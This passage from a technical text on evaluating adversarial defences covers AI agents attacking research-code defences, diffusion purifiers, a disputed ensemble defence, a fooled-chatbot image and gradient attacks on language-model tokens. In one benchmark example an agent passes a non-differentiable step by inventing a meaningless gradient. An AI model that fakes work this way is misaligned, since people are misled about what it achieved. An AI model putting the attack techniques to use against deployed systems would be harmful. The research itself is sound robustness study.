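The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in research code. Success on tidy exercises is therefore a poor predictor of success against defences in research code.

The earlier version shows where agents got stuck. It divided the work into four tasks, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on research code at that time, completed them for the following numbers of the 51 implementations:

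1. Run the defence correctly on an image: 31.
2. Make the calculation differentiable: 22.
3. Carry out a working FGSM attack: 13.
4. Extend it to PGD: 11.

Many failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Other failures involved the problems described in earlier chapters. One agent got past a non-differentiable step by writing its own gradient, which was just the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agents could follow the gradient but never found a way to repair it.

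Some of these defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the paper that described the attack didn't significantly improve its results. They also caution that a successful attack on the benchmark doesn't prove the original defence is broken, because they may have run the defence with poor settings or in a simplified form.

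These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. Researchers have also begun using agents to invent attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that found stronger gradient-based attacks on language models, and argues that every new defence should at least be tested against attacks written by such agents.

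## Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

Most of the checks in the previous chapter assume that an evaluator can compute the defended model's gradient. Researchers took several years to learn how to do this for purification defences, a popular family. In these defences, a generative model that has learned what typical images look like moves each input towards typical data, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The classifier needs no retraining, and the designer doesn't have to choose an attack to train against.

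For example, suppose that images have only two pixels, which are equally bright in typical images. The purifier replaces both pixels with their average, so it leaves typical images unchanged. The classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.45 and is correct when the score is positive. The image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.05.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 who ignores the purifier lowers the first pixel and raises the second. The result, (0.4, 0.6), would score −0.45, but the purifier turns it back into (0.5, 0.5). An attacker who lowers both pixels gets (0.4, 0.4), which the purifier leaves unchanged because it looks like a typical image. It scores −0.05, so it is still an adversarial example after purification, but only an attack that takes the purifier into account will find it.

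### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two of the nine defences from ICLR 2018 were purifiers. PixelDefend goes through an image one colour value at a time and replaces each with the value to which its model assigns the highest probability, within a small distance of the original. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. Defense-GAN searches for the list whose image is closest to the input and classifies that image instead.

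Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% on CIFAR-10 and Defense-GAN's to 55% on MNIST. Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy may come more from its imperfect search than from real robustness. A perfect search would leave the generator's own images unchanged, and some of those images fool the classifier, as (0.4, 0.4) does in the example.

### DiffPure

A diffusion model is an image generator that works by removing noise. Its designers add random noise to ordinary images and train a network to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a partly noisy image instead:

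1. Add noise to the input, which an attacker may have altered. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes through 100 of the model's 1,000 noise steps.
2. Use the network to estimate the noise in the current image, remove a small part of it and add a little fresh noise.
3. Repeat step 2 until the image is clean, which takes another 100 steps.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first stage doesn't need a network, because a single formula gives the noisy image:

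xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n,

where n is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the steps accumulate. With the standard settings, a is about 0.90 after 100 steps. Relative to the image, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most eight.

Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, while too much destroys the subject of the picture. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the amount of noise from 30 to 300 steps on CIFAR-10. As the noise increased, accuracy on unaltered images kept falling, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

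### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles. The first is memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer, and DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers so many times that the whole calculation has thousands. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. The second is depth, which can make the gradient vanish or explode, and the third is randomness.

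Nie and colleagues dealt with the memory problem using the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. The computer stores only the final image. It then solves the equation backwards to recover the earlier images, and solves a second equation alongside it to get the gradient.

This is exact only if the computer solves the equations exactly, but in practice it takes finite steps. Suppose a value shrinks in proportion to its size, and a crude solver takes 100 steps that each remove 10%. Going backwards, the solver adds 10% at each step. One step forwards and one back multiply the value by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so after 100 steps each way the solver reaches only 37% of the starting value. A network's derivatives depend on its input image, so an adjoint calculation that drifts like this computes them at the wrong images.

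Lee and Kim found that such errors can reverse a conclusion about whether a defence works. SODEF, another defence based on a differential equation, seemed to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method. When the attack used direct backpropagation, robust accuracy with SODEF was 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

Gradient checkpointing avoids this error by trading time for memory. Kang and colleagues apply it as follows:

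1. Run the whole purifier and store only the image after each step.
2. Take the last step, recompute its internal results from the stored image and backpropagate through that step alone.
3. Discard the internal results, keep the gradient and move to the step before.

The chain rule combines the gradients of the pieces into the same gradient that full backpropagation would give, as long as the recomputation reuses the original random numbers. Memory use stays nearly constant, even for 1,000 steps.

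### How the measured robustness fell

The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using two convolutional classifiers. The second is larger.

| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, BPDA | Replaced by the identity | 81.45% | |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% | 71.29% |
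| Lee and Kim, PGD | Through a shorter process | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues, DiffAttack | Exact, one step at a time | 46.88% | 45.31% |

A diffusion model can remove the same noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim backpropagated through this shorter process and tested the resulting images on the full defence. They ran PGD for 200 steps and used EOT with 20 random draws per step. The same attack with the adjoint method left 74.38% accuracy, so changing only the gradient calculation lowered accuracy by more than 27 points.

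DiffAttack combines the exact gradient with an extra loss. The purifier passes through each noise level twice, once while adding noise and once while removing it, and the extra loss pushes the two images at each level apart. Because this loss acts at many points in the purification, part of its gradient has a shorter path back to the input. The attack also averages over repeated purifications.

The extra loss may not have been necessary. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used plain PGD with gradient checkpointing, 200 steps and 20 draws per step. They measured 45.83% at the same budget, which they compared with the earlier figures of 71.29% and 51.13% for the larger classifier. Doubling the draws to 40 or the steps to 400 barely changed the result, giving 45.64% and 46.16% respectively.

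The depth of the denoising process doesn't seem to protect the model from these attacks. Li and colleagues also tested DDIM, a denoiser that adds no fresh noise and can take very large steps. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with a single step, even though the gradient through a single step is easy to compute.

Checking whether a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, a standard warning sign, would not have revealed the original error. In Kang and colleagues' tests on the smaller classifier, the black-box Square attack left 82.81% accuracy, and the white-box attack with the adjoint method left less. The white-box attack still overstated robust accuracy by about 24 points. Random noise in the defence also hinders black-box searches, which makes them a weak standard for comparison.

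AutoAttack was also a poor choice. With the same shorter process, Lee and Kim measured 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Kang and colleagues describe a problem that may contribute to such gaps. A random defence sometimes misclassifies an image by chance, so an attack that stops at the first wrong answer can end with an image that the model usually gets right. DiffAttack therefore keeps improving images that already seem to fool the model.

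### What better attacks changed

The new measurements also overturned advice on how to build purifiers. A variant called GDMP guides the denoising so that the purified image stays close to the input. One form of guidance raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.70% to 93.75%, and robustness measured with BPDA was almost the same with it (74.02%) as without it (75.23%). Under Lee and Kim's attack, however, robustness was 6.88% with guidance and 38.44% without, because staying close to the input also preserved the attacker's change.

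Nie and colleagues had also reported that purification makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. Under PGD, one such classifier had 69.03% accuracy without purification and 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps.

Lee and Kim then designed a better purifier, which cleans each image eight times and uses less noise in the early rounds. It kept 55.82% accuracy with the smaller classifier, nine points more than DiffPure, but adversarial training reached 66.01% with the same type of network. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 42.15% for their purifier and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network they compared. That lead is less certain because they ran the ImageNet attack for only 20 steps. They measured 38.71% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, but DiffAttack reduced it to 28.13% with the same type of classifier.

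An ordinary diffusion model learns to remove noise added to clean images. ADBM, a defence proposed by Li and colleagues, learns to recover the clean originals from adversarial images with added noise, which is the task a purifier has to perform. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

### Why the identity works for JPEG but not for diffusion

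BPDA with the identity, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, worked against JPEG compression in 2018, but DiffPure kept over 81% accuracy against it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain the difference by mapping how purifiers alter unattacked images. The identity is a reasonable approximation of simple filters and JPEG because their output stays close to the input, but a poor one of diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes.

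In the two-pixel example, the attack fails if it uses the wrong derivative for the purifier. Using the identity as that derivative gives the classifier's own gradient, (3, −2), so the attacker lowers one pixel and raises the other, and the purifier's averaging cancels the two changes. The true gradient through the purifier is (0.5, 0.5), so the attacker should lower both pixels. The identity gives the wrong direction even though the purifier leaves every typical image unchanged. For the identity to work, the purifier's output must resemble the input and also respond to small changes in roughly the same way.

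Wang and colleagues' attack results support their explanation only indirectly. They computed the attacks on a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using five random draws per step and a budget of 4/255. They then tested the images on other purifiers in front of a ResNet-50. The table shows how often the classifier was wrong.

| Images | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.6% | 4.8% |
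| PGD that ignores purification | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| BPDA with EOT | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| Gradient through the fast purifier | 82.2% | 63.6% |

Replacing the identity with the fast purifier's gradient strengthened the attack against both purifiers, especially DiffPure, where the error rate quadrupled. The attack used no information from either of them, so an attacker may not need DiffPure's exact gradient, just as a substitute network was enough against defensive distillation.

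Software can introduce the identity by accident. Some purifiers clean an image by repeatedly stepping down the gradient of a loss that measures how untypical it looks. If z is the current image, η the step size and g(z) that gradient, one step is

z′ = z − ηg(z).

For a single pixel, the derivative of z′ with respect to z is 1 − ηg′(z). By default, the PyTorch library treats a gradient computed inside such a loop as a constant. The second term then disappears, so the computed derivative of every step is 1, the same as for the identity function. With η = 0.25 and g(z) = 2(z − 0.5), for example, each step halves the effect of a change to the input. After ten steps the true derivative is about 0.001, but the attack uses 1.

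In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found this fault in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier from 2025. Two versions of CLIPure had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After Wesego and Rooshenas set PyTorch to keep the missing term, AutoAttack reduced both accuracies to 0.0%. Averaging over random draws would not have revealed the mistake, because the same term would have been missing from the gradient in every draw.

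### Removal or randomness?

Researchers disagree about why DiffPure still protects some images from attack. Nie and colleagues credited the first stage, which adds noise. As the noise accumulates, the distribution of altered images becomes more like that of unaltered ones, so the denoiser should produce similar results from both.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that the main cause of this robustness is randomness, which hides the best direction of attack. In their tests with 20-step PGD, DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04% when the attack used one random draw per step and 55.96% when it used ten. They then gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use.

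One test compared two purifiers that first add random noise to an image and then remove it. The one using DDPM, the original kind of denoiser, also adds fresh noise during the second stage, while the one using DDIM is random only in the first. When the attacker knew the noise from the first stage, the DDIM purifier lost almost all its robustness, but the DDPM purifier kept a large part. It lost most of the rest once the attacker also knew the noise from the second stage. If the first stage had removed the attacker's change, knowing the noise should have mattered much less.

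The sizes of the noise and the attack support this view. In any single value, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is about five times as large as the largest permitted change. But the noise is independent in each of the 3,072 values, while the attacker's changes add up along one direction. A change of eight levels in every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of about 0.17. The attacker's change is about ten times as large as the noise there, so noise alone can't hide it.

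However, this test gives the attacker more power than the usual white-box threat model, in which the attacker doesn't know the random numbers. Randomized smoothing also shows that noise can provide real robustness, although Liu and colleagues think it works by a different mechanism.

Removing the adversarial change also contributes to robustness. Liu and colleagues found that purifiers became more robust when their diffusion models were trained on adversarial changes, as did Li and colleagues with ADBM. Randomness alone would not explain those gains, but the evidence favours it as the larger cause, provided the random numbers stay secret. Li and colleagues' result with 40 draws suggests that noise in the estimate of the average gradient no longer limits the attack, though 45.64% remains an upper bound.

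### DiffBreak's smooth changes

DiffBreak, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), includes an attack that drops the ℓ∞ limit. It makes low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across the image. To keep the changes hard to notice, it limits LPIPS, which estimates how different two images would look to a person by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them.

Smooth changes work well against purifiers because they resemble the variation in natural images, which a diffusion model has learned to preserve. The simplest case is lowering both pixels together, as in the earlier example. Wesego and Rooshenas ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and 20 random draws per step. It reduced accuracy to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in one step.

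This 0% is not a further drop from 46%, because the attacker is allowed to make different changes. The 0% also depends on how much perceptual distance the evaluator allows. Wang and colleagues limited DiffBreak to the LPIPS distance that their own ℓ∞ attack produced. Under that limit, images computed on the fast purifier fooled DiffPure 53.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the ℓ∞ attack.

### TARO's claim

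TARO, the purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas propose, repeatedly adjusts the image instead of cleaning it in one pass. In each round, it adds a little noise to one copy of the image and more noise to another, then denoises both. The noisier copy loses more of the attacker's change but also more detail. For each pixel, TARO combines the two results into a target,

target = c + γ(f − c),

where c comes from the noisier copy, f from the other, and γ sets how much detail to restore. If c = 0.40, f = 0.50 and γ = 1.5, the target is 0.55, which lies beyond both. TARO moves the image towards the target and starts the next round. A second version, TARO-2-AA, adds a network trained on adversarial changes, which judges whether the part that TARO has removed looks like an attack.

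Wesego and Rooshenas report that TARO-2-AA kept 90.1% accuracy under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, run for 100 steps with 20 draws per step. They were testing their own defence, in three trials on 64 images, a sample size that gives a margin of error of about seven points either way. Attack images computed on DiffPure and transferred to TARO-2-AA left accuracy at 94.7%, so the direct attack was at least stronger than the transferred one.

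Their ℓ∞ results also need confirmation. With a budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10, they report 88.27% for TARO-2 (the basic version with two noise levels) and 86.91% for TARO-2-AA. The best CIFAR-10 entry that Boytsov and colleagues listed from RobustBench in 2024 had 71.1%. The attack on TARO was PGD with 20 steps and 20 draws, and it approximated the gradient by going through only one of the purifier's rounds.

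Wesego and Rooshenas ran a second test on 128 images, computing the gradient through every round. TARO-2's accuracy fell to 71.09%, but TARO-2-AA kept 87.50%. This test used AutoAttack with EOT, although PGD had been far more effective against DiffPure. Neither test used PGD with the full gradient, a combination that had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46%.

TARO-2 kept only 69.21% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, well below its ℓ∞ figure. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure did better under that ℓ2 budget (79.45%) than under the ℓ∞ one (46.84%). Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 attacks produce smoother, more widely spread changes, which are harder for TARO to correct. Alternatively, their ℓ∞ attack may have missed adversarial examples. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than three brightness levels, so some of the successful ℓ2 examples may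 already satisfy the ℓ∞ budget of eight levels. An evaluator could clip the changes in the others to that budget and count how many the model still misclassifies.

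## An ensemble defence of 2024 that passed the standard attack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported high figures for their defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, as TARO's inventors did for theirs. Other researchers then attacked it, made a serious mistake of their own and had to repeat the work. The defence shows the network several versions of each image, takes predictions from the network's inner layers as well as its last one, and merges the predictions with a rule that limits the influence of any single one.

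### Twelve channels instead of three

The defence shrinks a 32 by 32 pixel image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges each copy to the original size and stacks them with the original. The network therefore receives twelve values per pixel instead of three. The defence also adds random noise to each of the four versions, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which makes tiny involuntary movements, so people never classify a single still frame.

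They started from a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers and trained the whole network briefly on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Larger learning rates could also give good accuracy on unaltered images, but only small ones gave high accuracy under attack. That accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. Boytsov and colleagues' masked front ends also came from brief training at a very small learning rate, though the high accuracy under attack may have a different cause here.

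### Predictions from the inner layers

A linear probe is a linear layer that predicts the class from the values inside a trained network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached one to each layer of the ResNet152 and attacked the network's final answer. The probes on all but the last few layers still mostly gave the correct class. When they attacked an early or middle layer instead, the attack mainly affected that layer and those near it.

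They concluded that a classifier that combined the layers' predictions, which they call a self-ensemble, would be hard to attack. But each of these attacks was designed to fool only one layer. The experiment shows that fooling one layer doesn't automatically fool the rest, but it didn't test how hard it is to fool them together.

### How CrossMax combines predictions

Ensembles usually average their predictors' logits. This lets an attacker win by making one predictor extremely confident in a wrong class. In the example below, the image shows a dog, and the attacker has fooled only predictor C.

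| Predictor | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

The average picks "car". Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, works in three steps:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result for that class.
3. Take the median for each class, and choose the class with the highest median.

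| | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after step 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 |
| B after step 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| C after step 1 | −26 | 0 | −30 |
| A after step 2 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| B after step 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C after step 2 | −26 | 0 | −26 |
| Median | 0 | −2 | −1 |

CrossMax picks "dog". The first step removes the advantage C gained from its huge logit, and the median discards C's vote for "car" because the other two predictors disagree. The second step, meant to stop a class from winning through one outlier, is harder to justify because here it also lifts "ship" above "car", although every predictor ranked "ship" last.

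The method was inspired by the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so one very high bid doesn't set the price. For self-ensembles, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replace the median with a high-ranking value, such as the third highest, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

### The case for robustness

The main evidence came from the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first three rows of the table are for ResNet152 networks without adversarial training.

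| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.44% | 25.00% |
| Self-ensemble with CrossMax | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Three self-ensembles combined with CrossMax | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Best RobustBench entry cited | 73.71% | 42.67% |

After light adversarial training, the largest ensembles reached 78.13% and 51.28%, above every entry on the leaderboard. That training used FGSM, the one-step attack that had produced misleading gradients in earlier networks. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so the 71.88% has a margin of error of about eight points.

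Fort and Lakshminarayanan also report lower numbers for the same models. They list a ResNet-18 with 64.06% robust accuracy overall but 44.53% under one of the two attacks in the suite. Overall accuracy should never exceed the accuracy under any single attack. The model is random, so it probably classified some of the attacked images correctly when they were run through it again.

The second argument was visual. If an attacker alters an image so that an ordinary network classifies it as an apple, the change usually looks like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and took 400 gradient steps towards "apple" on their network, and the result looked like an apple. When they started from a photograph of a pear and allowed changes of up to 128 brightness levels, the same procedure added an edge down the middle and turned the pear into two apples. They proposed that a model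 whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

They also tested for gradient masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with an ordinary average. Accuracy under attack on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. However, the model with the average still added random noise and shifts to every image, so the test couldn't detect masking from those sources.

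### A jagged loss surface

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues published the retest in November 2024, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the 2020 study of thirteen defences. The results below are from the February 2025 revision.

They began by plotting the loss surface around an image. To make such a plot, an evaluator picks two directions, u and v, computes

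L(x + au + bv)

for a grid of small values of a and b, and draws the results as heights. If the model has a useful gradient, the plot usually shows a fairly smooth slope. For this defence it showed a jagged landscape, in which the slope at one point says little about the loss a short distance away.

The surface became smoother when the researchers fixed the random numbers or averaged the loss over many draws, so part of the jaggedness came from the randomness. Two neighbouring points can have very different losses because the defence drew different noise for each. A jagged plot is a good reason to distrust a gradient attack, but a smooth one wouldn't have ruled out a hidden gradient, because the plot covers only two directions out of 3,072.

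Zhang and colleagues then planted adversarial examples in the model, and the original attack found one in only 60% of these tests. The attack's failure on an image was therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### From 61.8% to 11.3%

The table follows the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the attack improved, always with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
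| Plain PGD | 54.0% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax, transferred to the defence | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% under AutoAttack to 14% under the best attack. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 images per dataset, so the final CIFAR-10 figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. Even at the top of that range, it is far below the original claim.

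Plain PGD already lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack, which is supposed to be the stronger test. The largest single drop, 21 points, came when the researchers replaced CrossMax with an average of the logits, computed adversarial examples on this simplified model and tested the real one on them. This transferred attack beat a direct attack with full knowledge of the defence, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018.

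### Why the simplified model was a better target

The dog example shows what CrossMax does to the gradient. The score for "car" is −2, which is B's logit for "car" minus B's logit for "dog". Small changes to the logits of A or C don't affect this score, so its gradient contains no information about how to fool A or C. A and B both rank "dog" first, so the score for "dog" is exactly 0 and stays there under any small change, which means its gradient is zero.

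As the image changes, the median for "car" may pass from B to A, and the gradient then comes from a different predictor. The score doesn't jump at that moment, unlike the outputs of k-winners-take-all, but the direction of attack changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe the attacker as playing cat and mouse with the predictor that currently supplies the score. They saw the switching as a source of robustness, but it also makes adversarial examples harder to find without necessarily removing them.

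When the predictors are averaged, each of the three always contributes a third of the score for every class. The gradient combines the changes that would fool A, B and C, so PGD can push the image in a consistent direction for many steps. If the resulting image fools most of the predictors, it will usually fool CrossMax too, since CrossMax tends to follow the majority.

This could have failed, because an attack on the average can succeed by inflating a single logit, as in the first table, and CrossMax would reject that image. The fall to 32.6% shows that many of the examples did not rely on a single inflated logit.

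The simplified model was also an unusually close substitute, because attackers could keep the defended network and change only the rule at the end. Attackers often have to train a substitute from scratch.

### The attackers' own error

The first version of the retest reported accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce this with his own code and got different results, so he examined the attackers' program. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the program had altered the images far more than the budget allowed.

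The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept every pixel within eight brightness levels of its input image, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel that started at 60 could therefore reach 68 after one round, 76 after two and 220 after twenty. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8 levels after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four.

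A budget of 160 levels makes the result meaningless, because it is large enough to turn every image grey. One of Fort's published attack images differs from its original by 83 levels, and the damage is obvious. Fort says the changes were up to 20 times the intended budget, the most the code permitted, while the figure in the revised report is ten times.

Fort found the fault in December 2024. Zhang agreed with his assessment by email, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later. The team then repeated the attacks within the correct budget, which produced the figures of 11.3% and 14%.

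They also now use separate scripts to generate and evaluate the adversarial images. The first script saves the images. The second loads them, compares each with the real original to check that it satisfies the budget, and measures the model's accuracy on them, so a mistake in how the attack keeps track of the original image can no longer go unnoticed.

This kind of error is easier to catch than an overestimate of robustness, because anyone with the original and altered images can subtract one from the other and run the model on them. Publishing the attack images would let readers settle most such disputes themselves.

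### Fort's remaining objections

Fort argued that the first retest had used a weak demonstration version of the defence, taken from a public notebook. Using the correct budget, he attacked a stronger self-ensemble built on all 54 layers of the ResNet152 and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. If the true result is close to 20%, it is less than half of the 46.29% that AutoAttack had measured for a self-ensemble of this type, and less than half of what the best adversarially trained network kept. His note, from January 2025, defends the original idea but doesn't propose a revised defence.

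Fort also disputes what counts as a failure. He showed a lecture audience two small images that his attack had altered by at most eight levels, along with a short list of possible classes. The network had changed its answer from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain", and most of the audience chose the same wrong answers. He argues that the network isn't wrong to change its answer if the alteration also changes what people see.

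If this happened often, it would be a problem for the benchmark. But Fort chose the two images, and a short list of classes makes it easier for people to agree with the network. He doesn't report how often people would misread a random sample of attacked images, or how they would classify the unaltered versions under the same conditions.

### Readable changes and robustness

A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following them towards a class produces features that people associate with that class. Adversarially trained networks have this property, unlike most ordinary ones. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which suggests that the property accompanies robustness however a network becomes robust.

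Fort and Lakshminarayanan needed the reverse to hold, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers on unaltered images with an extra penalty whenever the input gradient for a class pointed away from a reference direction. In the simplest version, this direction pointed from the current image to an example of the class. These classifiers were substantially more robust than ordinary ones, and those with better-aligned gradients resisted attacks better.

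This shows that training for readable gradients can increase robustness, but not that every network with readable gradients is robust. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, help to explain the gap. They split the input gradient g into a part that points along the directions in which typical images vary, g_on, and a remainder. Their measure of misalignment is

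‖g − g_on‖² / ‖g‖²,

the share of the squared gradient that lies outside those directions. They prove that, for very small random noise, this equals the share of the model's response that comes from untypical changes. Alignment therefore depends on a ratio. It says that the model reacts less to untypical changes than to typical ones, and nothing about how large a change it can withstand.

The two-pixel images from the previous chapter, where typical images have two equal pixels, give an example. Suppose a classifier computes the score x₁ + x₂ − 0.95 and is correct when the score is positive. Its gradient is (1, 1), which points along the line of typical images, so the misalignment is zero. The image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.05. Lowering both pixels by 0.03, which is less than 8/255, changes the score to −0.01 and makes the label wrong.

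Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments give another reason for doubt. They attacked CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, and at first their changes to the picture looked like the usual noise. When they added random noise and shifts during the attack, hints of buildings appeared, and when they composed the change from many resolutions, it became a recognisable picture of Cambridge. CLIP had no defence and was as easy to fool as before. Their robust classifier applies noise, shifts and several resolutions to every image it receives, so these may account for its readable gradients as well.

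### What survives

The experiment with CLIP led to the part of the work that has lasted, a method that writes an image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to full resolution. It optimises all the layers together instead of changing pixels directly. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) developed the method into a way of generating pictures with models trained only to recognise them. In the resulting images, the strength of coarse and fine detail follows roughly the same law as in natural photographs.

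*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) later used the method because pixel-by-pixel changes tend to exploit the quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others.

The same property also makes it useful for attacks. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used open copies of CLIP to alter a photograph of a sea turtle by up to 30 brightness levels, which took about a minute on one processor. GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus described the altered photograph as a cannon, while Gemini Advanced described a turtle.

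## Language models and inputs that change only in whole tokens

The chatbots received the altered photograph of a sea turtle as an image, so an attacker could change its pixels a little at a time. In text, an attacker has to replace, add or delete whole characters or words, and the gradient is a poorer guide to changes of that size. Attacks on text therefore often fail even when the model has no defence.

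### Tokens and their vectors

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. GPT-2, released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens in its list. A language model looks up each token in a table that assigns it a vector of several hundred numbers or more, and all later calculations use these vectors. The model then outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

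Backpropagation can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the vectors that represent tokens as easily as with respect to pixels. But the attacker can submit only tokens, and a small step along the gradient usually leads to a vector that matches no token. Image files also store whole numbers, but the gaps between neighbouring brightness levels are much smaller than those between tokens, so rounding hardly disturbs an attack that can change each pixel by up to eight levels.

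For example, suppose each vector has two numbers. The current token's vector is (1, 1), and the gradient there is (2, 1). Only two other tokens are available, A at (3, 1) and B at (1.2, 1.4). A step of one tenth of the gradient leads to (1.2, 1.1), where there is no token. The nearest token is still the original, at a distance of 0.22, while B is 0.30 away. An attack that returned to the nearest token after every step would therefore stay at the original token.

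One way to handle inputs that change only in whole tokens is to postpone choosing a token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructs a text from a model's internal values by searching freely over vectors and picking a real token only once per position, at the end. It then runs the model on that token to check the fit, because the tokens near a well-fitting vector may not fit as well.

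### Estimating the effect of a whole replacement

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to compare whole replacements. If e is the current token's vector, e′ is the replacement's and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e)·∇L.

This is the straight-line approximation behind FGSM, applied to a jump between tokens. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this form. Ebrahimi and colleagues used an equivalent form in which each token is a list of zeros with a single 1 at its own position. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026) that this works because multiplying the embedding table by such a list gives the same vector as looking it up, but the multiplication has a derivative and the lookup does not.

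Testing every single-character replacement in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 would take 13,800 runs of the model. HotFlip uses its estimate to rank them all after one forward and one backward pass. To combine several changes, it keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and recomputes the gradient for each.

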